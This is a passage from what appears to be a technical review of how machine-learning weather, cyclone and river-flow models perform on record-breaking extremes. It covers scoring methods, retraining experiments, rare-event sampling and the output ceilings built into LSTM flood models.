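Neither check is conclusive, however. The first leaves out every case in which HRES alone forecast a record. In 2022 HRES forecast about two and a half times as many heat records as GraphCast did, according to figures from Biegert and colleagues, so a test of this kind would exclude at least three-fifths of HRES's record forecasts, along with any false alarms among them. In the main version of the second check, the researchers measured GraphCast's errors against ERA5 but HRES's against the analysis from which HRES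 forecasts start. When they repeated the RMSE comparison with operational GraphCast and HRES both measured against the HRES analysis, HRES still had the lower error on the records.

### Counting misses and false alarms

A threshold-weighted score includes every day but gives weight only to the part of the forecast beyond a chosen threshold, such as the old record. The threshold-weighted CRPS for a threshold u and an outcome y is

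$$\mathrm{twCRPS}=\int_u^\infty\left(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\right)^2dz$$

Here F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, and the second term is 1 if the outcome is no higher than z and 0 otherwise. For an ensemble, it is easier to raise every forecast and observed value below the threshold up to the threshold, then apply the ordinary CRPS formula.

With a record of 40 °C, forecasts of 38, 41 and 44 °C from three members count as 40, 41 and 44 °C. If the day reaches 43 °C, the errors are 3, 2 and 1, an average of 2. The gaps between members add up to 8, which the fair formula divides by 6 and subtracts from the average error, giving a score of 2 − 1.33 = 0.67. If the day reaches only 38 °C, the outcome counts as 40 °C and the score is 0.33, a penalty for the false alarm. An ensemble with all its members below 40 °C would score 3 if the day reached 43 °C and 0 if it reached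 38 °C.

In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) applied this score to forecasts for 2020 from HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. They first converted each single forecast into a distribution, based on the outcomes of similar forecasts from the same model at the same place. If temperatures often reach 43 °C when a model forecasts 39 °C, the distribution reflects that error. After this conversion, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records at every lead time and for every quantity, including rainfall, which Zhang and colleagues had left out.

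This shows that GraphCast's forecasts contained useful information about coming records, but not that anyone could have used them to predict those records, because the researchers fitted the conversion to outcomes from the test year itself. If they had fitted it only to earlier years, it would have given every new record a probability of zero, since it can assign probability only to values that have already occurred.

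Biegert and colleagues, including Zhongwei Zhang, who led the *Science Advances* study, published a second paper in October. It covers records in 2022 and compares HRES with operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, another learned model. All four started from the same analysis, and the researchers scored them against it.

When only actual records counted, HRES generally won, as in the earlier study by Zhang and colleagues. With the score from the June paper, it did best at short lead times but lost its consistent lead. With a threshold-weighted version of squared error, it did worst at longer lead times. The errors on heat records explain much of the reversal:

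| Heat records in 2022 | Actual records missed | Forecast records that did not occur | Records forecast for each actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES raised many false alarms, and the learned models missed many records, so a score that ignores false alarms will favour HRES. The threshold-weighted squared error, however, penalises false alarms more than misses. If the record is 42 °C, a forecast of 41 °C incurs a penalty of 1 when the temperature reaches 43 °C, while a forecast of 43 °C incurs a penalty of 3 when it reaches only 41 °C. An emergency planner who would accept ten false alarms to avoid missing one heatwave should not use this score to choose a model.

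Biegert and colleagues conclude that the models contain roughly the same information about extremes and differ mainly in calibration, meaning how well their forecasts match what follows. Their results for wind support this conclusion less well. GraphCast missed 91% of wind records, and 68% of the wind records it forecast did not occur. For HRES, both figures were 62%. A more cautious model should miss more records, but a smaller share of the records it forecasts should be false alarms, so caution alone does not explain GraphCast's results.

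### Ensembles and the heat records of 2022

Much of this dispute arises from asking for one number when several outcomes are possible. In the earlier example, about five of the 50 members in a good ensemble would reach 44 °C. The ensemble mean would still be 38.6 °C, but the forecaster could see a 10% chance of a record.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared ensemble forecasts of heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead, from WeatherNext 2, an operational version of GenCast, and the IFS. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble predicted, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21% for GenCast. When London broke its record on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than every IFS member predicted, even in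 the forecast made 12 hours earlier.

The share of missed records does not count false alarms, so Wessel and colleagues also used the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if a record occurs and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if a record occurs and 0.09 if it does not. For records forecast three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the IFS ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. The threshold-weighted CRPS gave similar results.

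Part of the physics-based ensemble's problem was a bias that forecasters can correct. Three days ahead, about 1.5 times as many records occurred as the IFS ensemble's probabilities implied. Weather services routinely use past errors to adjust such forecasts. After a simple adjustment, only 9 to 16% of records were above every member's forecast, about the same as for WeatherNext 2. But the adjusted ensemble predicted too many records, and its Brier score was only 14% better than the original's.

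Wessel and colleagues also found that on record days, HRES was warmer than the mean of the IFS ensemble in more than 80% of cases. They attribute this to HRES being a single run, which does not shrink toward the mean. But an ordinary ensemble member would be above the mean only about half the time, even on record days, so HRES must also have differed from the ensemble in some other way, perhaps because of its finer grid.

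These results depend on which estimate of past weather the forecasts are judged against. Of the 622,799 heat records that Wessel and colleagues found in ERA5 for 2022, only about half were also records in the HRES analysis. They used the HRES analysis for their main results because it is newer and more detailed. Judged against ERA5, the IFS ensemble had a better Brier score than either learned model for records three days ahead, although the learned models were better at three and a half days. An older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, showed the opposite pattern for 2020, clearly beating the IFS ensemble when judged against ERA5 and doing worse than it when judged against the HRES analysis.

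Measurements from 5,778 weather stations are a more independent test, though both analyses also use them. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for station records was 10% better than the IFS ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. However, 50 to 52% of station records were still above every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for the IFS ensemble. A forecast for a grid box is an average over an area, so it can miss extremes at a single station.

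The study covers only heat and only one year. ECMWF has since given its ensemble a finer grid, so the comparison does not apply to the current system.

### How far beyond the old record

In most of these comparisons, a temperature counts as record-breaking even if it beats the record by only a tenth of a degree. Each record is also specific to a place and month, so 30 °C in May may be a record in one city and ordinary in another farther south. GraphCast uses the same weights everywhere on the globe, so it may have learned from many such afternoons elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues consider their definition of extrapolation strict because it requires at least one variable to lie outside its range for that place and month. This is still much weaker than requiring the weather to be unlike anything in the training data.

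Wessel and colleagues defined records relative to the period up to 2017, but Van Velthoven and colleagues report that the version of WeatherNext 2 used for the 2022 forecasts was trained on data through 2021. Some of the "records" may therefore have been no higher than temperatures in the model's training data for the same place.

Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this by counting only values beyond the records of 1979 to 2021. They also measured how far beyond. If r is the old record and s is the standard deviation of that month's highest values from year to year, the depth of a heat record x is

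$$d=\frac{x-r}{s}$$

A record's depth is the number of standard deviations by which it beats the old record. If the old record is 40 °C and the standard deviation is 1.5 °C, a temperature of 43 °C has a depth of 2. The researchers compared WeatherNext 2 and three other learned ensembles with the IFS ensemble on heat, cold and wind in 2022, two to ten days ahead. Judged against ERA5, the learned ensembles had better threshold-weighted scores for heat and cold at almost every depth and lead time. Their advantage on heat grew with depth, whereas it would be expected to shrink if they could not predict temperatures above the old record. It grew partly because the IFS ensemble predicted too many deep records. For wind, the learned ensembles' advantage shrank as records became deeper and lead times longer. All the forecasts were on a coarse 1.5-degree grid, which smooths out local peaks.

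The argument that learned models do not generally fail beyond past records is therefore strongest for heat. Researchers on both sides agree that the older deterministic models predict too few records and underestimate how extreme they are, which is reason enough not to base warnings on those models alone. The evidence for wind is less favourable to both older and newer learned models. Researchers have studied rainfall records much less.

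Forecasts of records broken by very large margins remain the hardest to judge, because a single test year contains few separate events of this kind, even if each covers many grid points. One example is the Pacific Northwest heatwave of 2021, which Tandon notes broke local records by up to 5 °C. Wessel and colleagues accept that learned models may still have limits beyond their training data. They suggest testing this more directly by removing extreme events from the training data, retraining the model and checking whether it can still predict them.

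## Storms stronger than any in the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) had already run such a retraining test on tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, for *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that the training data contain no example of it.

### Removing the strongest cyclones

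The researchers used FourCastNet, an early learned model that predicts 20 atmospheric variables six hours ahead. They measured each cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. From ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 they made five training sets:

| Training set | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | The quarter of the data in which pressure fell below 988 millibars somewhere in the tropics |
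| Random removal | An equal amount of data, chosen at random but without removing any strong cyclones |
| No strong western Pacific cyclones | Data with pressure below 988 millibars in the tropical western Pacific |
| No strong Atlantic cyclones | Data with pressure below 988 millibars in the tropical North Atlantic |

A pressure of 988 millibars in ERA5 corresponds roughly to a Category 3 cyclone. The researchers trained five networks on each set, each with different random starting weights, because the starting weights can affect what a network learns. Each of the 25 networks took about a week to train on four graphics processors.

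The test covered 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 millibars in ERA5, which the researchers treated as Category 5. For each storm, they ran each of the five networks in a set from 51 slightly different starting states, producing 255 forecasts.

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 kilometres per hour in one day. Almost all the forecasts from networks trained on the full set or the random-removal set predicted that its pressure would fall below 970 millibars, although about a day late. The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that Lee would weaken at first and then strengthen slowly. None of their forecasts showed the pressure falling below 980 millibars within five days, so they predicted a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5.

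The other storms followed the same pattern. When forecasts began a day before a cyclone's pressure fell below 988 millibars, the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted the first day of strengthening with some skill. The predicted storms then almost stopped intensifying near the limit of the training data. When forecasts began a day after the cyclone passed that limit, the networks predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 millibars, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

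The networks trained after random removal did about as well as those trained on everything, so having less data does not explain the failure. The networks trained without strong cyclones matched the others on global weather, on the tracks of the Category 5 storms and on the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms. A weather service relying on the usual scores would therefore have missed the problem.

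This test was harsher than most real forecasts. The networks had to go from Category 2 to Category 5 without any tropical examples in between, whereas a model trained on the full record has many very strong cyclones to learn from. The result rules out extrapolation across that gap, but a model might still extrapolate a shorter distance beyond the strongest storm on record. The researchers tested only FourCastNet, partly because newer models cost much more to train. They expect other models to have the same limit because those models also learn to predict the next state of the atmosphere from earlier ones.

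### Learning from storms in another ocean

The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many pressures below 988 millibars, because winter storms in the middle latitudes often reach them. Those storms did not help the networks forecast strong tropical cyclones, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the different physics of the two kinds of storm. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from heat released when water vapour condenses, and its strongest winds blow near the centre. A midlatitude storm gets its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, and its low pressure is less closely linked to strong wind.

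Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did help. Networks trained without strong western Pacific cyclones correctly predicted that every Category 5 storm tested there would intensify, and they often predicted pressures well below 970 millibars. Networks trained without strong Atlantic cyclones had similar success in the Atlantic. This surprised the researchers because FourCastNet's inputs implicitly identify each location, so the networks could have learned to predict strong storms only where they had occurred in the training data.

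The transfer was only partial. In the western Pacific, the forecasts were about as good as those from the fully trained networks for just three of 13 storms. One possible reason is that the networks making these forecasts had fewer strong cyclones to learn from, because excluding those in the western Pacific removed about half of the strong cyclones in the data.

### The Dubai rainfall of April 2024

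*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of transfer translocation: a model learns about an event from equally strong or stronger events of the same kind in other places. In extrapolation, it learns from weaker events in the same place. The distinction matters for the storm that flooded Dubai on 16 April 2024 and caused an estimated $3 billion in insured losses.

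The researchers compared forecasts of the rain that fell in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 kilometres wide around the city:

| Source | Highest 12-hour rainfall (mm) |
|---|---|
| ERA5, April 2024 | 60 |
| ERA5, highest value in 1979–2021 | 33 |
| GraphCast, five days ahead | 55 |
| GraphCast, eight days ahead | 41 |
| FuXi, one day ahead | 44 |
| FuXi, five days ahead | About 25 |

GraphCast's five-day forecast for the Dubai storm had two-thirds more rainfall than anything in its training data for that area, which looks like extrapolation. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm fairly accurately, so GraphCast did not succeed where simulation failed.

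The researchers first looked at what was new about the storm. The southerly wind and the humidity were both high for Dubai, but neither was unprecedented. Their combination was new, at least locally, and carried far more moisture northward than in any earlier case there.

The researchers then searched the training data for similar storms elsewhere. They tracked low-pressure centres across the Northern Hemisphere, kept those from November to April and excluded any near a tropical cyclone. Between 20 and 50 degrees north, they found many storms with a similar structure and at least as much rain. The wettest produced 126 mm in 12 hours. So although the Dubai storm was unprecedented for the city, it was well within the range of such storms across the hemisphere.

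Next they checked whether GraphCast used information from far away when it predicted rain in Dubai. For a forecast six hours ahead, they calculated how much the predicted rainfall P would change if each input value X changed slightly:

$$\frac{\partial P_{\text{Dubai}}}{\partial X}$$

Nearby values mattered most, but the forecast also responded to conditions from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. The researchers take this as support for translocation, because it means GraphCast could have learned from distant storms during training.

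This evidence is indirect because the calculation shows which parts of today's weather affect a forecast for Dubai, not which past storms shaped the network's weights. GraphCast uses the same weights everywhere, so training on a storm over Florida could improve its forecasts for Dubai even if each forecast used only local information. Retraining GraphCast without the similar storms, as in the cyclone experiment, would settle the question, but the researchers judged this too expensive.

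To look for extrapolation, the researchers tested GraphCast on five of the wettest storms of the same type from 2020 to 2023. Each produced 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours, less than the wettest storm in the training data. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. The researchers argue that if the model underestimates extreme rain even within its training range, it is unlikely to have extrapolated in Dubai. However, they chose these storms for their heavy rain, so even a good forecast would probably have been too low on average, for the same reason as with record temperatures.

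Unfamiliarity is not the only cause of such errors. FuXi predicted 44 mm for Dubai one day ahead but only about 25 mm five days ahead, although the storm was equally unfamiliar. Sun and colleagues attribute most of the drop to smoothing. Neural networks tend to learn large patterns more readily than small ones, and minimizing squared error favors blurring a heavy shower whose position is uncertain, as it does with hurricanes. FuXi lost much more detail than GraphCast at longer lead times, probably because of its architecture and its training, which put more emphasis on reducing error many days ahead.

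### Rare storms and unusual tracks

Newer models trained to produce ensembles have less of this smoothing. In October 2026, Chalumeau and colleagues published results for 178 tropical cyclones of at least hurricane strength, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. The models' training data included earlier strong cyclones, so the study tested them on rare storms, not on a kind of storm missing from the data.

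To score a forecast of a storm's location, the researchers turned the positions predicted by the ensemble into a smooth map of probability density, p. They then checked the density at the place y where the storm actually was, and averaged over T forecast times:

$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(y_t)$$

A lower score is better. In 2025, FGN averaged 12.13 and the IFS ensemble 13.06. The difference of 0.93 means that FGN typically gave the storm's true position about two and a half times as much probability density as the IFS ensemble did. By this score, FGN led on about 90% of the 41 storms that could be compared. The learned models in the 2021–2023 test were trained only on ERA5, and their leads were smaller. GenCast beat the IFS ensemble on 68% of storms and FourCastNet 3 on 58%.

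The location score has two limitations. It counts only ensemble members in which the tracking program found the storm, and the researchers dropped 12 of the 53 storms from 2025 because too few members qualified. They also chose only storms that had occurred, so the test does not penalise a model for predicting cyclones that never formed.

FGN did less well on cyclone strength. For most of the forecast period, its peak winds and GenCast's were weaker than those in the HRES analysis, while the IFS ensemble's average error stayed below 10%. Both learned models were trained first on ERA5, where cyclone winds are weaker than in the HRES analysis, and then on the HRES analysis itself, but their storms remained closer in strength to those in ERA5. The weak winds may therefore come partly from the training data, although the comparison cannot prove it.

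The models did preserve the link between wind and pressure. Across all the forecasts, the rank correlation between FGN's peak winds and lowest pressures was −0.83, compared with −0.88 in the HRES analysis. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that stronger winds always came with lower pressure.

*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies and found that learned models consistently predict cyclone tracks well but are weaker on intensity. In forecasts of Hurricane Helene in 2024, for example, three learned models matched the main US physics-based model on the track but underestimated the low-level winds.

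Good average track forecasts can also hide trouble with unusual paths. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons*, sorted 104 cyclones in the Northwest Pacific from 2020 to 2024 by the shape of their tracks. They compared Pangu-Weather with ECMWF's physics-based model, starting both from ECMWF's analysis:

| Type of track | Number of storms | Pangu-Weather's average track error compared with ECMWF's |
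|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83 | 13.5% smaller |
| Sudden turn | 14 | 9.4% larger |
| Loop | 7 | 32.9% smaller |

Typhoon Khanun, which made two sharp turns within five days in 2023, was particularly difficult to forecast. Pangu-Weather's average error was 18.8% larger than the physics-based model's. Pangu-Weather was about as accurate for the first day or two, but less accurate after that.

Xu and colleagues suggest that learned models have too few examples of sudden turns. Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because looping tracks were even rarer in their sample and Pangu-Weather handled those much better than the physics-based model did. They also suggest that when the large-scale winds steering a typhoon are weak, its path depends more on details near its centre, which learned models blur. Their evidence for this is inconsistent, because they report that the storms Pangu-Weather predicted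 better had the weaker steering pattern. The percentages are also uncertain, since the sample included only 14 sudden turns and seven loops.

### Steering a simulator towards extremes

When the training data contain only a few strong storms, making the training loss count rare events more heavily can help a model predict them. Sun and colleagues point out that this cannot help when the data contain none.

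Building physical laws into the model is another common suggestion. The cyclone experiment gives some reason to doubt that this would be enough. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds around a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy

$$g\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV$$

In this equation, g is gravity, Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the wind speed around it and f represents the effect of the Earth's rotation. The inward force from low pressure balances the outward forces on the circling air. FourCastNet's forecasts violated this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre. But the networks trained on all cyclones violated it about as badly as those trained without strong ones, and still predicted Category 5 storms fairly well. The missing balance therefore does not explain why the networks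 trained without strong cyclones failed.

A third option is to create the missing examples with a physics-based simulation. Without intervention, a simulation would have to cover thousands of years to produce a few once-in-a-thousand-year events. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) use a learned model to decide which simulations to continue. They tested the method on week-long heatwaves over France and the US Midwest in PlaSim, a simplified global climate model.

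The researchers first trained a surrogate on 100 years of PlaSim output. To produce extreme heat in the week beginning 1 August, they then started 400 slightly different PlaSim simulations on 2 July. Every five days, the simulations paused and the surrogate made 100 quick forecasts from each one. The average temperature it predicted for the target week became that simulation's score, θ. The program copied simulations with high scores and ended those with low scores, keeping the total at 400. It changed the copies slightly so that they would develop differently. The program skipped selection in the early rounds to give the simulations time to spread out.

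In the first round of selection, the expected number of copies of simulation i is

$$E[N_i]=\frac{e^{C\theta_i}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{C\theta_j}}$$

where C sets how strongly the method favours high scores. Suppose there are only two simulations, with rescaled scores of 0 and 1, and C is 2. The exponentials are 1 and 7.39, and their average is 4.19. The cooler simulation gets 0.24 copies on average and the warmer one 1.76.

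Hot summers are too common in the sample after selection, so the method corrects for this when it estimates probabilities. Each copy of the warmer simulation gets a weight of 4.19/7.39, or 0.57, and each copy of the cooler one gets a weight of 4.19. On average, the copies of each original simulation have a total weight of 1 again. Later rounds of selection update these weights in the same way.

With 400 simulations, the method gave accurate estimates for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, while 400 unsteered simulations were accurate only up to about once in 50 years. The researchers could check these estimates because PlaSim needs little enough computing power to run 50,000 times without steering. For heatwaves expected once in 10,000 years, the method produced examples with less than a hundredth of the usual computation. The gain in the precision of the estimated probabilities was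 smaller for France, at most 25 times and about ten times for the rarest events.

When the researchers ran the surrogate 50,000 times without PlaSim, it gave the wrong frequency even for heatwaves expected about once a decade. It was still accurate enough to rank PlaSim's simulations by how likely they were to become very hot, while PlaSim supplied the physics of the heatwaves.

The method therefore needs a realistic simulator and a surrogate that ranks simulations well. Lancelin and colleagues do not claim that PlaSim's rare heatwaves are as frequent as real ones. They expect the method to work for tropical cyclones too, but they have not tested this.

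### Turning an ordinary hurricane into an extreme one

In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched directly for one extreme event. They asked what small changes to the weather on 22 September 2022 would have turned Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Canada, into a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the US East Coast in 2012.

They used NeuralGCM, a hybrid model that solves equations for the large-scale atmosphere and adds learned corrections for processes it cannot represent. A program can differentiate the whole model, which means it can calculate how a small change to any starting value would affect the forecast. The search repeats four steps:

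1. Run a 48-hour forecast from the current starting state.
2. Compute a loss that measures how far the result is from the desired storm.
3. Work backwards through the model to find how each starting value affects the loss.
4. Change the starting values slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The loss has three parts:

$$J=(x_G-g)^2+\frac{\alpha_i}{N}\sum(\mathbf{x}_T-\bar{\mathbf{x}}_T)^2+\frac{\alpha_t}{N}\sum(\mathbf{x}_G^{+}-\mathbf{x}_G)^2$$

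The first part compares the forecast near Sandy's landfall, x_G, with a target g that corresponds to extremely low pressure. The second penalises differences between the new starting temperatures and the ERA5 ones. The third penalises sudden changes in the first hour of the forecast, which would indicate unrealistic noise in the starting state. The two values of α set the strength of these two penalties.

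After 1,000 repetitions, the altered Fiona turned sharply west and reached 919 millibars near the coast, compared with 940 for Sandy. Most of the effect came from changes to a jet stream trough that then merged with the hurricane. Changing only the area around the hurricane left the storm on roughly its original path. The same search turned four other Atlantic hurricanes into storms of 922 to 936 millibars.

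Hakim and Agrawal ran 1,000 forecasts from starting states with random changes about as large as those the search found, and none came close to the storm's westward track or low pressure. This shows that the search is efficient, but also that the storm may be very unlikely, and the method does not estimate its probability. The storm needed a trough about as cold as the coldest air that weather balloons had measured at that height in the region at that time of year.

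The result also depends on how large a change the researchers allow. With a penalty five times as strong, the storm reached only about 940 millibars, and with no penalty it reached 896.

The model's coarse grid is a more serious limitation. Its points are 2.8 degrees apart, or about 310 kilometres at the equator, which is too far apart to represent the core of a hurricane. The model's ordinary forecast for Fiona had a central pressure of about 985 to 990 millibars for most of the two days, while the real storm's was 930 to 935. When Hakim and Agrawal ran the altered starting state on finer versions of NeuralGCM, the storm still formed and its central pressure reached 927 and 929 millibars, but even the finest grid was too coarse to represent the core. The jet stream may seem more important than the hurricane only because the model represents it better.

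Neither group has retrained a weather model on the extremes it produced, so it is unknown whether such examples would improve forecasts of real extremes. The cyclone experiment suggests that the examples would need realistic physics as well as extreme values, since deep midlatitude storms did not help FourCastNet predict tropical ones. A simulated hurricane without a proper core might not help either.

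## River floods and the limits built into a network

Hydrologists predict a river's flow from the rain and snow that fall on its catchment, the land that drains into it. The machine learning model they use most often cannot predict a flow above a certain maximum, no matter how much rain falls. Anyone can calculate this maximum from the model's weights, and it can be lower than floods in the training data.

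### How an LSTM turns rain into river flow

Traditional river models come in two main kinds. A conceptual model treats the catchment as a few connected stores of water, such as snow, soil moisture and groundwater, and calculates how much water moves between them each day. A process-based model represents the physical processes in more detail. Hydrologists tune both kinds against measured flows, usually one river at a time.

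A long short-term memory network (LSTM) learns the relationship between weather and flow from past records. It typically takes in a year of weather, one day at a time, along with fixed facts about the catchment such as its slope and soil, and predicts the flow on the last day. From each day to the next it carries a list of numbers, the cell state c, which can do the job of the stores in a conceptual model. For each number in the list, the daily update is

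$$c_t=f_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,g_t, \qquad h_t=o_t\tanh(c_t)$$

The network calculates f, i, g and o from the day's inputs and the previous day's values of h. The forget gate f, the input gate i and the output gate o lie between 0 and 1. They control how much of the old memory remains, how much new information enters and how much of the result the network uses. The new information g lies between −1 and 1. If the old cell state is 2, f is 0.9, i is 0.5 and g is 0.8, the new cell state is 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.2. The predicted flow is a weighted sum of the hidden values h plus a constant, the bias b:

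$$\hat{y}_t=b+\sum_k w_k\,h_{k,t}$$

Hydrologists usually score such models by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which compares the squared errors with those of always predicting the river's mean flow:

$$\mathrm{NSE}=1-\frac{\sum_t(\hat{y}_t-y_t)^2}{\sum_t(y_t-\bar{y})^2}$$

*Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2022) tested models on 498 US catchments. For 1996 to 2014, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) had a median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) of 0.71, compared with 0.63 for both the conceptual Sacramento model and the process-based US National Water Model. A perfect model has an NSE of 1, and always predicting the mean observed flow gives an NSE of 0.

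This advantage matters most on rivers without gauges, where hydrologists have no flow records for tuning a traditional model. Only a few per cent of the world's catchments have gauges. Google runs an LSTM-based service that publishes free flood forecasts for more than 80 countries. In results from 2024, its researchers tested the model on 5,680 gauges, using only rivers and years absent from the training data. They compared it with GloFAS, the global flood model that ECMWF operates for the European Union.

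For floods that occur about once in five years, the LSTM's five-day-ahead forecasts were about as reliable as GloFAS's same-day estimates. GloFAS had an advantage in this comparison because hydrologists had tuned it on some of the test rivers. Both models missed many floods or raised false alarms. The LSTM's average score for five-year floods, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the Southwest Pacific. The tests included no floods rarer than ten-year ones, so they provide little evidence about unprecedented floods.

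### The ceiling

Because o lies between 0 and 1 and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) between −1 and 1, every hidden value lies between −1 and 1. No term in the weighted sum can therefore exceed the absolute value of its weight, and the prediction must satisfy

$$\hat{y}_t<b+\sum_k|w_k|$$

Suppose a network has three hidden values with weights of 2, 1 and −0.5, and a bias of 0.2. Its output cannot exceed 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 3.7. Researchers usually train on standardised flows, so this limit is 3.7 standard deviations above the mean flow. If the mean is 10 cubic metres per second and the standard deviation is 5, the limit is 10 + 3.7 × 5 = 28.5 cubic metres per second, however much rain falls. When the river reaches 40 cubic metres per second, the prediction is at least 11.5 too low. Researchers inferred the soft cap in learned weather models from forecast errors, but this limit follows from the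 network's equations.

The network's design imposes a ceiling on its predictions, and training determines how high that ceiling is. The weights can take any size, and they tend to grow when the training data contain high flows that the network would otherwise underpredict. Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, measured the effect on 531 US catchments by training a separate LSTM for each catchment and another on all of them together. In a test decade, more than 6,000 daily flows exceeded the ceilings of the single-catchment networks, while only ten exceeded the ceiling of the shared network.

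The shared network uses the same output weights for every river, so large floods in wet catchments raise the maximum flow it can predict for dry ones too. A dry catchment's record flood may also resemble an ordinary flood elsewhere, which makes translocation possible. Traditional models, by contrast, usually do best when hydrologists tune them to a single catchment. Many researchers have kept this practice with LSTMs. Of 150 LSTM studies from 2021 to 2023 that Kratzert and colleagues surveyed, 122 used models trained on individual catchments. Poor flood predictions in such studies may reflect a lack of varied data more than a general weakness of LSTMs.

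### Three hundred millimetres in a day

Training on many catchments does not remove the ceiling. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, trained five LSTMs, each with 64 hidden values, on 196 Swiss catchments. They expressed each day's flow as the depth of water, in millimetres, that it would form if spread over the whole catchment, so that it could be compared with rainfall. The average ceiling was 73 mm per day. The training data included 66 days above that ceiling, the largest at 183 mm.

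The researchers then tested the networks with design rainfall, the statistical estimates of rare storms that engineers use to plan infrastructure. For 201 days of heavy rain across 25 catchments, they replaced the measured amounts with those of storms expected once in 50, 100 and 300 years. The highest flow the LSTMs predicted was 60 mm, for a day with 304 mm of rain. Even 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days did not raise the predicted peak.

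Baste and colleagues compared the LSTMs with a hybrid model that combines the flows from 16 versions of HBV, a conceptual model, with parameters set by an LSTM. In the three catchments with the strongest response, the 300-year storm had 39% more rain than the 50-year storm. The LSTMs' predicted flow rose by 6% and the hybrid's by 51%. Hydrologists generally expect a larger share of the rain to reach the river in larger storms, because more of the ground becomes saturated, but that share fell in the LSTMs' predictions.

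The LSTMs' predictions stopped at 60 mm, short of their 73 mm ceiling, partly because of the gates. The product of i and g is always between −1 and 1, so a single day's rain, however heavy, can add less than 1 to any number in the cell state. Baste and colleagues found that most of the signal from one-day storms never reached the cell state, because the input gate filtered it out or the forget gate discarded what the network had stored. Three-day storms filled the cell state further, and the tanh function then became a tighter limit, because raising a number in the cell state from 2 to 3 raises its tanh only from 0.96 to 0.995.

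Larger networks and more varied data helped:

| Training data | Hidden values | Largest flow in training (mm/day) | Ceiling (mm/day) | Highest prediction for design storms (mm/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss | 64 | 183 | 73 | 60 |
| Swiss | 256 | 183 | 120 | 76 |
| Swiss and US | 64 | 299 | 115 | 84 |
| Swiss and US | 256 | 299 | 193 | 110 |

All four networks' predictions stayed well below the largest flow in their training data, so the networks failed even without having to extrapolate. Only 66 days, about 0.01% of the first network's training data, exceeded its ceiling, and fitting them better could have worsened its predictions for ordinary days. Extreme floods may also involve different processes, such as water running over the surface instead of through the soil. Baste and colleagues could not separate these causes, but they suspect the training more than the LSTM design. Giving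 extra weight to the largest errors raised the ceiling from 73 to 110 mm, but the highest prediction only from 60 to 63 mm.

Because the storms were artificial, there are no measured flows to measure the prediction errors against. The researchers changed only the rain and left temperature and sunshine unchanged. With the real rainfall on the same 201 days, the LSTMs had a slightly lower RMSE than the hybrid, 1.08 mm compared with 1.22 mm.

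### Floods withheld from training

Frame and colleagues tested extrapolation on real floods. They trained an LSTM and tuned the Sacramento model only on years in which a river's highest flow was no larger than a five-year flood, then tested both on years with rarer floods. They also tested a version of the LSTM whose equations conserve water, so that water entering a catchment must either be stored or leave.

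| Model | Median NSE in years with rare floods | Median bias in the highest 2% of flows |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.81 | −17% |
| Water-conserving LSTM | 0.77 | −24% |
| Sacramento model | 0.66 | −31% |
| National Water Model | 0.67 | −20% |

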